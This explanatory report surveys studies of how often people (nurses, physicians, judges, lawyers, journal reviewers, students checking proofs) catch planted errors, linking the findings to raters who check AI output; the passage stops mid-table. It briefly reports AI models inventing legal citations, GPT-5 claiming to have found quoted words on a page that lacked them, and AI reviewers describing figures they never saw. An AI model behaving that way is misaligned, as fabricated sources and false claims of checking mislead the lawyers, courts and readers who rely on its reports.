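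White and colleagues found the same divide in an earlier simulation, in which a second nurse checked a drug using a checklist. When the checklist didn't mention the patient's identity, 15% of nurses noticed that the drug was for the wrong patient, compared with 80% when it told them to verify the patient's identifiers. Pfeiffer and colleagues report that White's team also added a question meant to make nurses think critically about the treatment, but that it did not help them find errors in clinical decisions, which requires knowledge that a prompt can't supply.

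In work from 2001 summarised by ISMP, Grasha and colleagues put artificial errors into medication carts and sample pharmacy orders. Pharmacists doing an independent check caught 95% of the errors, regardless of their workload or how long they had been on shift. Most of this checking is comparison, which pharmacists practise a great deal.

ISMP uses the 95% figure to calculate that a double check can reduce an error rate from 10% to 0.5%. The calculation is right if every error is as easy to catch as the ones in the carts. If the errors were wrong doses like those Douglass and colleagues planted, a double check that caught 33% would reduce the rate from 10% to 6.7%.

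### Does a second checker help?

Developers often collect several labels for the same answer, so it matters how much a second rater adds. If two people each catch an error with probability $c$, and their misses are independent, at least one of them catches it with probability $1 - (1-c)^2$. For the wrong dose, where $c$ is 9%, that gives 17%. For the wrong vial, it gives 79%. In the double checks by Douglass and colleagues, pairs of nurses caught each error more often than this formula predicts. The nurses may have helped each other, but with only about 20 pairs in each group, the difference could also be due to chance.

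A later trial, *Is independent double checking superior to single checking* (2026), had about as many nurses but gave them far more chances to catch an error, and its result points the other way. The 82 nurses, from two children's hospitals, worked in pairs through two-hour simulations, sometimes with one nurse checking alone and sometimes with both checking separately. They had 640 opportunities to catch a planted error and caught it in 72.2% of them. Single checks caught 66.3% and independent double checks 77.7%. If the two nurses' misses had been independent, double checks should have caught about 89%, so the second nurse added only about half the expected improvement.

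Part of the shortfall seems to come from *social loafing*, the tendency to make less effort when somebody else shares the job. Nurses with under five years' experience caught 26% more errors when they were the only checker than when they were the first of two. Adding a second nurse did not help this group, which caught 73.0% of errors alone and 67.0% in pairs, a difference that chance could explain. Experienced nurses improved from 63.2% alone to 82.5% in pairs. The second check added about five minutes to each set of drugs.

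ISMP suggests another reason why two checkers can miss the same error. Some mistakes come from a momentary lapse, such as a slip in arithmetic, which a colleague who repeats the calculation is unlikely to make. Others come from something in the surroundings, such as a confusing label, which will confuse the colleague too. The assertive tone of an AI answer is a cause of the second kind because it can mislead both checkers.

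Loafing would matter less among preference raters who work alone and don't know whether anyone else will see the answer. But a rater who knows that the developer collects five labels per answer might reasonably assume that someone else will look up the dose.

These simulations mostly test people who know that a check is part of the exercise, and even so some of them skip it. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, hospital staff prepared an opioid for a simulated patient in a room full of planted hazards. They found or avoided a median of six out of eight. That total includes hazards almost everyone avoided, such as drawing up the wrong volume, which 95% got right. The rates for errors that staff had to notice were lower:

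- 55% noticed that the patient had a documented allergy.
- 55% noticed that the drug had the wrong strength or form.
- 60% noticed that the name on the wristband differed from the one in the electronic record.
- 63% noticed that the drug had expired.

Participants carried out a median of one of the double check's seven steps, and fewer than half checked the dose. Doctors were more likely than nurses to identify the allergy and less likely to check the expiry date, which suggests that people check most carefully for what their job has taught them to look for.

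### Errors met while answering patients

Many doctors now receive AI suggestions while they are busy with something else. AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare quality research, notes that plans to have humans review AI output rely on effective and consistent reviewers, which humans aren't always. *Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking, can lead doctors to miss errors they would have caught in a proofreading test.

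Patients in the United States often message their doctors through an online portal. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, many primary care physicians use AI to draft their replies because messages and paperwork are increasing. Biro and colleagues (2025) simulated this work with 20 primary care physicians and 18 messages, each with a drafted reply. Four of the drafts contained errors, which PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes as factual errors or potentially harmful omissions.

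The physicians could edit each draft, send it unchanged or write their own reply. According to a summary by epocrates, a clinical reference service, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal adequately with each error, a catch rate of 25% to 35%. On average, they missed two thirds of the erroneous drafts, and only one physician dealt with all four. Yet 90% of the physicians called the drafts trustworthy.

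Physicians had some reason to trust the drafts, since 14 of the 18 (78%) were sound and sending them all unread would have been much faster. But the benefit of trusting the drafts is spread over all the patients, while the harm falls on the few who receive a harmful reply.

The experiment recorded only what the physicians did with the drafts. Some may have noticed an omission and decided it could wait for the next appointment, so the physicians may have noticed slightly more than a third of the errors.

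### Flawed advice during diagnosis

Qazi and colleagues in Lahore ran two trials of automation bias in diagnosis. For the first, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, they recruited 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI training that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the suggestions for three of the cases. According to the trial's registration on Veeva, *Automation bias in physician LLM diagnostic reasoning*, the errors were subtle, but a trained doctor should have been able to spot them.

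Three other physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. They gave credit for the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. Physicians given error-free suggestions averaged 84.9%, and those given flawed suggestions averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physician's first choice of diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the flawed group.

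The averages cover all six cases, but only three contained planted errors. If the flawed suggestions did not lower performance in the other three, the loss in the affected cases was twice the average, or about 28 points. Physicians would then still have put the right diagnosis first in slightly over half of the cases where they received a flawed suggestion.

The 14 points measure the harm that the planted errors did, and the share of errors that physicians noticed can't be calculated from them. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of the physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT. A physician who never opened the suggestions could score full marks without detecting anything. Another might recognise that a suggestion was wrong and still fail to find the right diagnosis. A third might overlook the planted error and still do well because it concerned a minor piece of evidence.

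The comparison group received good advice, so some of the 14 points may reflect the loss of that help, and the trial had no group working without AI to show how much. An experiment by Jabbour and colleagues gives an idea of the proportions. Clinicians made three kinds of diagnosis with and without the help of an AI model, and the researchers deliberately biased some of the models. According to Physician's Weekly, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time on their own. An ordinary model raised this by 2.9 points, and a biased model lowered it by 11.3. In that experiment, then, most of the gap between good and bad advice came from the harm done by the bad advice.

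Jabbour's team also tested a common remedy, having the AI explain its answers. The biased model lowered accuracy by 9.1 points with explanations and 11.3 points without them, a difference small enough to be due to chance. According to an editorial quoted in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, time pressure in a real clinic would probably make the problem worse.

In the second trial by Qazi and colleagues (2026), some of the 72 physicians saw the AI's suggestions with accuracy cues, which indicated how likely the advice was to be right. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest. Cues probably helped more than explanations did because an explanation adds reasons to believe a suggestion, while a cue can give physicians reason to doubt it and help them focus their limited time on the suggestions that most need checking. However, the two experiments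 also differed in many other ways.

Cues would be harder to provide for preference labelling. Someone has to know or estimate how reliable an answer is before the rater sees it, and developers pay expert raters largely because they don't know this. A cue that marked an unreliable answer as reliable would also lead raters to check it less carefully.

### Why the catch rates differ so much

Radiologists in Cologne caught at least 80% of planted errors, and the physicians in the study by Biro and colleagues caught about 33%. The radiologists were looking for errors, which may explain some of the gap, but the two studies also differed in the profession, the documents and the errors themselves. No clinical study has yet given the same errors to the same kind of clinician with and without a warning. The closest is the trial by White and colleagues, in which a single line on a checklist raised the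 catch rate from 15% to 80%. All of those nurses knew they were checking a drug, and the line helped by telling them exactly which detail to verify. ISMP accordingly recommends checklists that name specific items over ones with a general instruction to compare the label with the order.

Many preference raters are asked in general terms to judge "accuracy", which is closer to the checklist without the prompt. A developer could instead ask, for example, whether every dose is right for the patient's weight. Such questions would probably help most with errors the developer had thought of, and might draw raters' attention away from others.

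Detection also depends heavily on where the evidence against an error can be found. Anyone who reads both sentences can catch a contradiction within a report. Only a clinician who opens the patient's record can see an allergy, and 45% of the staff in the opioid simulation failed to identify it. A wrong dose in a prescription may be visible only to someone who already knows the right one. Preference raters seldom have a patient's record, so they rarely face errors that depend on one unless the user has typed in the relevant details. They mostly face contradictions, which are easy to catch, and errors that require their own knowledge, which appear to be the hardest. Raters can look things up, but first they need to suspect that something is wrong.

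Omissions are hard to catch for a similar reason. A reply that fails to tell a patient with chest pain to call an ambulance may contain only true sentences. To notice the gap, a doctor has to think of what the reply should have said. A fluent draft makes this less likely, because the doctor starts from the draft's list of topics instead of making one. Writing down the essential points before reading the draft would avoid the problem, but it would use up most of the time the draft was supposed to save.

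More time does not guarantee a higher catch rate. The physicians in the first Lahore trial had more than 12 minutes per case, and the flawed suggestions still lowered their scores by 14 points. The pharmacists in Grasha's study did equally well under light and heavy workloads. Extra time probably helps only raters who have some reason to check an answer, because those who already believe it will spend the time on something else.

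That makes trust the hardest of these problems for AI developers to solve, because raters trust a model more as it improves. In the study by Biro and colleagues, more than one in five drafts contained an error, and most of the physicians still let the errors through. When a model errs in only one answer out of 50, a rater has even less reason to check any particular answer.

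## How often do lawyers and judges catch planted errors?

No experiment seems to have measured how often lawyers catch a false citation planted in a legal document. The closest controlled studies instead planted flaws in the scientific research that an expert witness presents in court. Judges in the main study were as likely to admit flawed research as sound research. Court records also include more than 2,000 cases in which AI models invented citations or other material, but only those that somebody noticed.

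### Flawed science in the courtroom

In the United States, a judge decides whether a jury may hear a scientific expert. Since the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in Daubert v. Merrell Dow, judges have had to consider whether the expert's science is sound. Kovera and McAuliff (2000), in *The effects of peer review and evidence quality on judge evaluations*, tested whether judges can tell. Each judge read either a sound version or a flawed version of an expert's psychological research, rated it and said whether they would admit it.

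The study used three flaws. Suppose, as an invented example, that an expert claims leading questions distort children's memories:

- **Missing control group:** The researchers ask every child leading questions, so they can't know how many mistakes the children would have made anyway.
- **Confound:** The researchers compare two groups, but they also wait a month longer before questioning the group that gets the leading questions. The delay might explain the mistakes.
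- **Experimenter bias:** The interviewers know what result the researchers expect and may steer the children towards it.

Only 17% of the judges would have admitted the research, and its flaws made no difference to their decisions. They kept out about 83% of both the flawed and the sound versions. Because the catch rate equals the false alarm rate, d′ is zero, so these decisions show no ability to distinguish flawed research from sound research. An auditor who counted only the flawed versions would report the 83% catch rate and miss the equally high false alarm rate.

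But whether a judge admits evidence is a crude measure of what the judge noticed. A judge may exclude sound research as irrelevant to the case, or spot a confound and leave it for the lawyers to raise in front of the jury. The judges' ratings of the research were more informative. Judges with scientific training rated the sound research higher than untrained judges did, and rated the research with a confound lower. Training probably helps, but the researchers didn't assign it at random, and judges who have studied science may differ from their colleagues in other ways.

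The researchers also varied whether a peer-reviewed journal had published the work, which did not affect the judges' decisions. In a later experiment, Chorn and Kovera (2019) gave judges testimony based on either a reliable or an unreliable intelligence test. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*, judges were likely to allow the testimony in both cases.

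Judges rely partly on attorneys to point out bad science, but *Expert Evidence*, Kovera's summary of the laboratory's research, reports that attorneys are similarly poor at identifying it. In one experiment, attorneys read the facts of a case and an expert's proposed testimony. The lack of a control group did not affect whether they would ask the judge to exclude the expert. This measure is crude too, because attorneys have a reason to attack damaging testimony even when it is sound.

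If flawed research reaches the jury, jurors may miss the flaw too. In *I Spy with My Little Eye* (McAuliff and Duckworth, 2010), 223 jury-eligible members of the public read about a simulated child sexual abuse case. A defence expert described a study of witness memory that was either sound or had one of the same three flaws. Jurors rated the study lower than the sound version when it lacked a control group, but not when it had either of the other two flaws.

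A missing control group may be easier to notice than a confound because the description mentions only one group. To notice a confound, the reader has to think of another explanation for the result, even though every sentence in the description may be true. A doctor who reads a wrong dose has a similar problem.

In an experiment with a written trial transcript, an opposing expert made jurors more sceptical of all the expert testimony but no better at telling good research from bad. In signal detection theory, this is a change in the jurors' criterion with d′ staying about the same.

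These experiments show why several layers of review can miss the same error. The attorney, the judge and the juror may all overlook a confound because none of them has learned to look for one.

### The missing experiments on legal documents

Researchers have recently planted errors in contracts, briefs and court opinions, but mainly to test AI models. For *Better Call CLAUSE*, Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025) used AI to alter more than 7,500 contracts, for example by removing a necessary term or making two clauses contradict each other. A legal expert confirmed that the categories of error were realistic. Three specialists in language processing then reviewed a sample of the alterations and accepted 98.6% of them. Because the reviewers were shown the errors, this figure does not measure how many a lawyer would find in an ordinary contract review.

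*Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) has the closest data on legal professionals. Verma took real citations from court opinions and briefs and changed either the cited case or the page number. Three legal analysts with litigation experience then judged whether each citation supported its claim. Their verdicts matched the expected ones 88% of the time for court opinions and 84% for briefs.

These percentages combine verdicts on altered and unaltered citations, so they are not catch rates. Verma collected the verdicts to check the planted errors, so a mismatch could mean that the planted error was faulty. The analysts also had the cited opinion in front of them and knew which citation to check.

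The sample was also small, with each analyst judging only 23 citations per collection. On the briefs, two analysts matched about 91% of the expected verdicts and the third matched 70%, a difference of five citations. All three analysts judged ten of the brief citations, and the agreement statistics imply that 28 of those 30 verdicts were the same. Someone who gave that same verdict every time, without reading anything, would have matched the analysts' verdicts more often (93%) than two analysts matched each other (87% on average).

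Williams (2026) argues in *From Process to Evidence* that lawyers can't decide how far to trust an AI tool without knowing how often it fails, how serious the failures are, and how likely someone is to catch them. Existing studies of legal AI measure how often particular tools fail, but not how often people catch the failures. Courts and bar associations nevertheless treat careful human review as the main protection. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a case Williams describes, a lawyer filed documents containing invented material even though the lawyer's firm had a written policy requiring independent verification of AI output.

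Warnings also have a limited effect. Scientific American describes a Boston University experiment in which researchers warned students about particular weaknesses of ChatGPT. Students who were told that its summaries of academic sources are inaccurate checked them more often. A warning about its mathematics had no significant effect, and few students checked the calculations. Some said they trusted AI with mathematics, and some blamed the time limit.

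### False citations in real court filings

Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier court decisions, and AI models sometimes invent such decisions, which are natural errors rather than planted ones. In the best-known example, Mata v. Avianca, a New York judge penalised two lawyers in 2023 for filing a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI hallucinations, *AI Hallucination Cases*. On October 12, 2026, it listed 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to Vaquill (2026), a legal technology company. Williams gives a total of over 2,293. In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate tracker, which reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in late October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

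Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most cases in Charlotin's database involve people representing themselves. They often can't afford a lawyer or a subscription to a commercial legal database. But lawyers also appear regularly. Stanford CIS examined the American entries involving lawyers in 2025 and found 114 cases, after removing a duplicate and two entries that concerned self-represented people.

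If the filer doesn't check the citations, the job falls to the opposing lawyers, the judge's clerks or the judge. There seems to be no count of how often each of them is the first to notice, but individual cases show that any of them can miss a fake:

- In Noland v. Land of the Free, a 2025 California appeal, the opposing lawyers apparently learned of the invented citations only when the court demanded an explanation. Verma notes that the court declined to award them a penalty payment, partly because they had not raised the problem.
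- *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes a case in which invented decisions got past both the lawyer who filed them and the trial judge. The judge's order relied on them until a higher court cancelled it.

An opposing lawyer has a strong incentive to find a fake citation, since exposing one can discredit the other side. The opposing lawyers in *Noland* still missed the fakes. A preference rater has much less to gain from looking up a case.

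### Why the database cannot give a catch rate

Calculating a catch rate requires knowing how many errors went uncaught. Charlotin's database contains only cases that reached a court decision. He notes that the full number of fake citations is necessarily larger, but nobody knows by how much.

The database doesn't show what share of flawed filings courts catch, because it leaves out the ones they missed. Suppose each of its 2,184 cases represents one flawed filing. Courts would have caught 91% of flawed filings if they had received 2,400 in total, but 11% if they had received 20,000.

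It also leaves out some fakes that people did catch. An opposing lawyer might point out an invented case privately, and the filer might withdraw the document before a judge writes about it. A judge might also ignore a suspicious citation because the argument fails for other reasons.

For the same reason, growth in the database doesn't show whether courts are getting better or worse at catching fakes. More filers may be using AI, more judges may be checking citations, or more people may be reporting cases to Charlotin. The large share of self-represented people is also hard to interpret. They may file more fakes than lawyers do, or courts and opponents may check their documents more closely.

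A researcher could estimate a real catch rate by checking every citation in a random sample of old filings and counting how many of the false ones the opponent or the court had noticed. This would be slow, because a single brief can contain hundreds of citations. Planting false citations in documents for lawyers to review would be quicker, and the researcher would know where every planted error was.

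### How LePhantomCite plants false citations

In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) tested AI models on a set of documents that would also suit a planted-error audit of lawyers and judges. To build the set, called LePhantomCite, the Princeton researchers collected 245 briefs filed in federal appeals courts between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT was released. They took 1,000 excerpts and planted errors in half of them. They used five types of error, modelled on mistakes in real filings.

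| Type of error | Original | Altered version | Share caught by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case does not exist | 133 S. Ct. 1017 | 446 Cal. Rptr. 4th 183 | Over 80% |
| Name and reference belong to different cases | Cinel v. Connick, 15 F.3d 1338 | Boone v. Vinson, 15 F.3d 1338 | Over 80% |
| Wrong page | 830 F.3d at 514 | 830 F.3d at 511 | 53% |
| Misquotation | "falls within those carve-outs" | "resides within those exclusions" | 95% |
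| Misrepresented ruling | "These rules cannot support a claim" | "Any private policies cannot support a claim" | 83% |

A reference such as "15 F.3d 1338" gives the volume, the series of law reports and the first page of the case. The researchers invented cases by changing one of these to an implausible value. They made misquotations by replacing one or two words with synonyms, without changing the meaning. When they replaced a case or its name, they changed every mention in the brief so that a reader couldn't find the error by comparing them.

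Misrepresented rulings were the hardest errors to plant convincingly, so the researchers added 300 AI-written summaries of cases' main rulings. They checked all 300 by hand against Westlaw, a commercial legal database, and found only 42 correct. The other 258 are natural errors, so LePhantomCite contains both planted and natural errors.

Some of the planted errors are easier to catch than real ones. The altered reference in the table's first row cites a fourth series of the California Reporter, which was still in its third series in 2025, so a California lawyer might spot the error without looking anything up. AI models usually invent references that look normal, so an audit with these excerpts could overstate how many invented cases lawyers catch.

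GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, could search legal databases and the web, and it caught 84.4% of the errors overall. But only 40.8% of the passages it flagged contained an error. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, run in the company's coding tool, caught 62.8%, and 76.1% of its flags were correct. Developers have since released stronger models, but even these results suggest that AI can do much of the checking if a person has time to dismiss the false alarms.

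The AI also found more than ten errors that were already in the original briefs. In one, described in the Princeton researchers' blog post *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, lawyers cited volume 216 of a law report when they meant volume 276.

### Looking up a case and reading it

Anyone can search a complete database to check whether a case exists and whether its name matches the reference, even without legal training. But American lawyers have no complete free database. In the Princeton tests, 132 correct citations were missing from CourtListener, a large free collection of court opinions. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, wrongly flagged 65.9% of them, and GPT-5 flagged 25.0%. A person without a Westlaw subscription could easily make the same mistake. Canada has a free database with nearly complete coverage of recent decisions, so a Canadian court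 can reasonably expect even self-represented people to look up their cases.

Looking up a case can confirm that it exists but not that it supports the claim. Verma describes a real filing that correctly cited Zubulake v. UBS Warburg, a well-known case about preserving evidence, but quoted the court as calling a lawyer's duty to supervise "nondelegable". The quoted sentence does not appear in the opinion, but a lawyer who remembered the case might find it convincing because it fits the subject.

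Verma's experiment shows that a wrong page number is much harder to catch than a wrong case, at least for AI models. The 14 model configurations caught 93% to 100% of citations in which Verma had substituted an unrelated case. When Verma changed only the page number, they caught 37% to 61% in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. In one example, the altered citation led to a page about competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation as support for a rule about misleading statements and claimed to have found the relevant words on the page.

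A wrong page number is often a minor error, because the right passage may be a few pages away in the same opinion. Misstating what a court decided is much more serious. The low catch rates for wrong page numbers show that the models did not read closely, but not how often they would miss a misstatement that could change the outcome of a case.

In *When Citations Mislead?*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) tested misstatements more directly. They used AI to write 3,396 short claims about decisions of New York's highest court. Some claims were accurate, some contradicted the decision, for example by reversing its outcome, and others added something the decision never mentioned. Given the full decision, the best models classified up to 97% of the claims correctly. Across the models, claims that lacked support were harder to detect than claims that contradicted the decision. A reader has to check the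 whole decision to confirm that something is missing, while a single sentence can confirm a contradiction.

When Verma told the models to check that any quoted words appeared on the cited page, they caught 10 to 28 percentage points more of the wrong pages in court opinions, but they also flagged more of the correct citations. The nurses in the study by White and colleagues caught far more wrong-patient errors when a checklist named the detail to verify. More specific instructions might therefore help lawyers too, though nobody seems to have tested this.

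Fixing the visible part of an error can also make the rest harder to notice. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware case in which a lawyer removed the quotation marks from invented quotations but left the false statements of law in the brief. A search for the exact words would then no longer expose the problem, and a reader would have to compare the statements with the decisions themselves.

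An AI developer can run the database search automatically before a lawyer rates an answer, so the lawyer can focus on whether the cases support the claims. If an answer cites ten cases and each takes ten minutes to read, checking it takes 100 minutes, and the rater still has a second answer to check. A rater who is paid per comparison has a good reason to skip most of the reading.

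## How often do scientists catch planted flaws in papers and proofs?

Reviewers for medical journals have caught between 8% and about 33% of the errors that researchers planted in test papers, so looking for faults does not guarantee a high catch rate. Radiologists proofreading short reports caught at least 80%. Checking proofs is also difficult because mathematicians don't always agree on whether an argument contains an error.

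Most of the figures for journals come from four experiments. Baxt and colleagues (1998) sent an invented paper to the reviewers of an emergency medicine journal. At the BMJ, Godlee and colleagues (1998) altered a paper that the journal had already accepted, and Schroter and colleagues later altered three published trials. Emerson and colleagues (2010) wrote two versions of an invented trial, one with a positive result and one without, and sent them to reviewers at two orthopaedic journals.

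| Test paper | Reviewers | Planted errors | Average number caught | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency medicine, 1998 | 203 | 10 major | about 3.3 | about 33% |
| BMJ, 1998 | 221 | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| BMJ, 2004, first paper | 607 took part in the trial | 9 major | 2.58 | 29% |
| BMJ, 2004, second paper | as above | 9 major | 2.71 | 30% |
| BMJ, 2004, third paper | as above | 9 major | 3.0 | 33% |
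| Orthopaedics, 2010, no difference found | 210 across both versions | 5 | 0.85 | 17% |
| Orthopaedics, 2010, positive result | as above | 5 | 0.41 | 8% |

The experiments used different papers and errors, so the table can't show whether orthopaedic surgeons are worse reviewers than emergency doctors. Emerson's team deliberately made its five errors subtle, which probably explains much of the gap.

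### Which flaws reviewers notice

The paper in the emergency medicine experiment described a trial of a migraine drug and contained 13 minor errors as well as the 10 major ones. Its results did not support its conclusions, and 68% of the reviewers did not notice. (The journal wanted to know whether a fake paper could identify its good reviewers, and those whom editors already rated highly did catch somewhat more.)

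This is surprising, because a reader can catch such an error by comparing two parts of the same text, which clinicians are usually good at. But a radiology report is short, and its findings sit just above its summary. In a journal paper, the results may be in a table several pages before the conclusions, with a confident interpretation of them in between. A contradiction is probably easy to catch only if the reader still remembers the first part when they reach the second.

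Schroter and colleagues give the fullest breakdown by type of flaw in their later analysis of the BMJ trial. Reviewers most often caught biased randomisation, which medical researchers learn early to check for. Researchers also have to report in the paper how they assigned patients, so reviewers know what to look for and where.

The researchers say editors should not expect reviewers to catch errors about a study's context in particular. To judge whether a study was needed, for example, a reviewer has to think about work that the paper may not mention. Doctors have the same problem when they check a drafted reply for omissions.

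Reviewers also differed a good deal from one another. *Keep calm and carry on*, an essay on the failings of peer review, gives a standard deviation of 1.9 errors for the first BMJ paper. If every reviewer had had the same 29% chance of catching each of the nine errors, the standard deviation would have been

$$\sqrt{9 \times 0.29 \times 0.71} \approx 1.4$$

The variance (the standard deviation squared) was therefore about twice what chance alone would produce. The extra spread is consistent with individual reviewers' catch rates varying around 29% with a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points. Some of that variation must come from differences in skill, but some could come from differences in effort or in how much each reviewer wrote down.

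Journals usually ask more than one person to review a paper. Three average reviewers, each missing 71% of the errors, would together catch $1 - 0.71^3$, or 64%, if their misses were independent. The real figure is probably lower, because reviewers tend to miss the same errors.

### Hidden names, signed reports and training

Godlee and colleagues tested whether reviewers would be more careful if the authors' names were hidden from them or if they were asked to sign their reports. Neither change noticeably affected the catch rate. The group averages ranged from 1.7 to 2.1 of the eight weaknesses, a spread that could be due to chance.

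A fifth group received the paper in the journal's usual way and did not know about the study. Their performance did not differ from that of the other groups by more than chance could explain. Knowing about the study therefore seems to have primed reviewers only weakly, if at all. Reviewers who knew about it were aware that somebody was interested in their report, but not that the paper had been tampered with.

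Training looked more promising at first. After all the reviewers in the 2004 trial had assessed the first paper, some attended a one-day workshop on what editors want and how to appraise a trial, others received a package of exercises on the same material, and a control group received nothing. The researchers sent out the second paper two to three months later and the third about six months after that.

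| Average number of the 9 major errors caught | Second paper | Third paper |
|---|---|---|
| Taught themselves from the package | 3.14 | 3.37 |
| Attended the workshop | 2.96 | 3.18 |
| No training | 2.13 | 2.71 |

On the second paper, the trained reviewers caught nearly one more error than the untrained ones. The gap narrowed on the third paper and was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the reviewers' starting scores and the number of comparisons. The gap on the second paper was partly due to the untrained reviewers catching fewer errors than they had in the first, and the second paper's errors may have been harder to catch.

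The reviewers expected more from the training. More than 80% in each training group thought their reviews would improve, which is a reason not to judge a course by asking those who took it.

One effect did last in the self-taught group. On the third paper, 91% of these reviewers recommended rejection, compared with 74% of the untrained reviewers. The training package may have improved their judgment, since a paper with nine major errors deserves rejection, or it may only have made them harsher. The trial couldn't distinguish between these explanations because it had no control paper without planted errors.

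*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled four trials with 616 reviewers and found no effect of training on the quality of reports, although the trials' results varied widely. It also reports that trained reviewers in the BMJ trial spent an average of 117 minutes on a paper, compared with 109 for untrained reviewers.

The BMJ courses taught human reviewers general principles. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) tried more specific instructions on AI reviewers. Alharbi planted 145 errors in 55 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, and left evidence against each error in the paper. For example, an altered abstract claimed a 2.5-fold increase in speed while the results still gave 2.25. Two AI models caught 12.1% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review, and 22.2% when told to check the abstract's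 numbers against the tables and the claims about figures against the figures.

Both models are well behind current ones, so the rates are out of date. The improvement is more interesting because it resembles the one seen when nurses used a checklist that included verifying the patient's identity. It was limited, though, and 78% of the errors still went undetected. The models also had weaknesses that a human reviewer would not share. For example, half of the reviews they wrote without access to the figures described the figures anyway.

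### The same errors in a paper with a positive result

The trial in Emerson's test paper compared two ways of giving antibiotics to surgical patients. One treatment worked better than the other in one version of the paper, while the second version showed no clear difference. Both versions had the same methods section, word for word, and the same five planted errors in the same places. Of the 238 reviewers randomly assigned to one version or the other, 210 returned a review.

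Reviewers of the positive version were more likely to recommend publication (97.3% compared with 80.0%), scored the identical methods higher, and caught fewer than half as many errors, according to the trial's own figures and *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a summary by EASE, a European association of science editors. The preference for the positive version was clearer at the *Journal of Bone and Joint Surgery*, where 98% recommended publishing it and 71% recommended the other version, according to Science News. At the second journal the figures were 97% and 90%, a gap that chance could explain.

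Reviewers who read the positive version reported an average of 0.41 of the five errors each, so at least 59% of them reported none. The share would be exactly 59% if no reviewer reported more than one error, and higher if any did.

The experiment can't distinguish between two plausible explanations. Reviewers who liked the result may have read the methods less critically and missed the errors, or reviewers may have noticed the errors equally often but reported more of them when they wanted to justify a lukewarm recommendation. The higher score for the identical methods fits the first explanation slightly better, since a reviewer who had seen the flaws would have had a reason to mark the methods down.

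Povl Riis, a former editor of the Danish Medical Journal, described a similar effect to Science News. His team had sent Scandinavian reviewers a paper with planted errors, either in English or in their own language. The reviewers rated the English version as stronger and more often missed its errors, perhaps because English made the work seem more important.

Preference raters could easily behave the same way. A cardiologist who agrees with an answer's recommendation has less reason to check the argument for it, and the developer could not tell from the label whether the cardiologist had checked.

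### Do reviewers stop once they have found enough?

A reviewer who reports two of eight errors may have been able to find more. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, unknowingly reviewed a BMJ test paper with eight planted errors. In a letter to Times Higher Education, Greenhalgh recalls telling the journal that the paper had a number of fatal flaws, listing three, and offering to look more closely if the editors wanted a fuller account, which they never requested. Greenhalgh suspects that many reviewers did the same, recommending rejection in a quick paragraph and returning to their own work.

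Greenhalgh also objects to the idea behind the experiment, arguing that the BMJ's staff treated reviewing as a technical task of spotting errors when it is a matter of interpretation and judgement. An editor mostly needs to know whether to publish a paper, and one fatal flaw is as good a reason to reject it as eight.

Schroter and colleagues conceded that some reviewers may have stopped once they had found enough errors to reject a paper. Their data allow a partial test of this explanation. Reviewers who thought a paper was publishable had good reason to list what needed fixing, so if early stopping explained most of the low counts, they should have reported more errors than reviewers who recommended rejection.

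Reviewers who rejected a paper reported more flaws than those who did not. Over 60% of them mentioned the paper's biased randomisation, compared with fewer than 40% of the others. In the study by Baxt and colleagues, too, the reviewers who recommended rejection caught the largest share of the major errors. Roughly a third of the reviewers of the first BMJ paper did not recommend rejection. Greenhalgh's explanation can't account for what they missed, because it applies only to reviewers who had condemned the paper.

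Emerson's experiment is an even harder case for the objection. Nearly everyone who read the positive version recommended publishing it, so almost nobody can have stopped because the paper was beyond saving. They still caught only 8% of the errors. (Some may have noticed an error and thought it too small to mention, which is a different objection.)

Greenhalgh's point is still partly right. Reviewers who find more errors are more likely to reject a paper, so the rejecters would report more errors than the others even if many of them stopped listing errors early. The number they reported is therefore only a minimum for the number they noticed, and nobody knows how many more they noticed. Greenhalgh's own three flaws would have been above the average of two if all three were planted, since flaws in the original paper would not have counted.

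A preference rater who finds one dangerous error in an answer can stop there and choose the other answer, and the label will be right. But if the developer also trains a model on the rater's written criticisms, stopping early leaves out most of what the rater knew.

### Checking a proof line by line

A mathematical proof ought to be an ideal place to plant an error, because each line should follow from the earlier ones and a reader can in principle check everything without running an experiment or looking anything up. But studies of how people check proofs have mostly used arguments written by students. The errors in these arguments are natural, but the researchers identified them in advance, so scoring works the same way as for planted errors.

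In Selden and Selden's *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts* (2003), eight undergraduates specialising in mathematics or mathematics teaching judged four arguments for the theorem that if $n^2$ is a multiple of 3, then $n$ is a multiple of 3. One of the four was a valid proof, which served as a control. The students' first verdicts were right 46% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing.

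One of the flawed arguments goes roughly like this:

| Line | Statement | Does it follow? |
|---|---|---|
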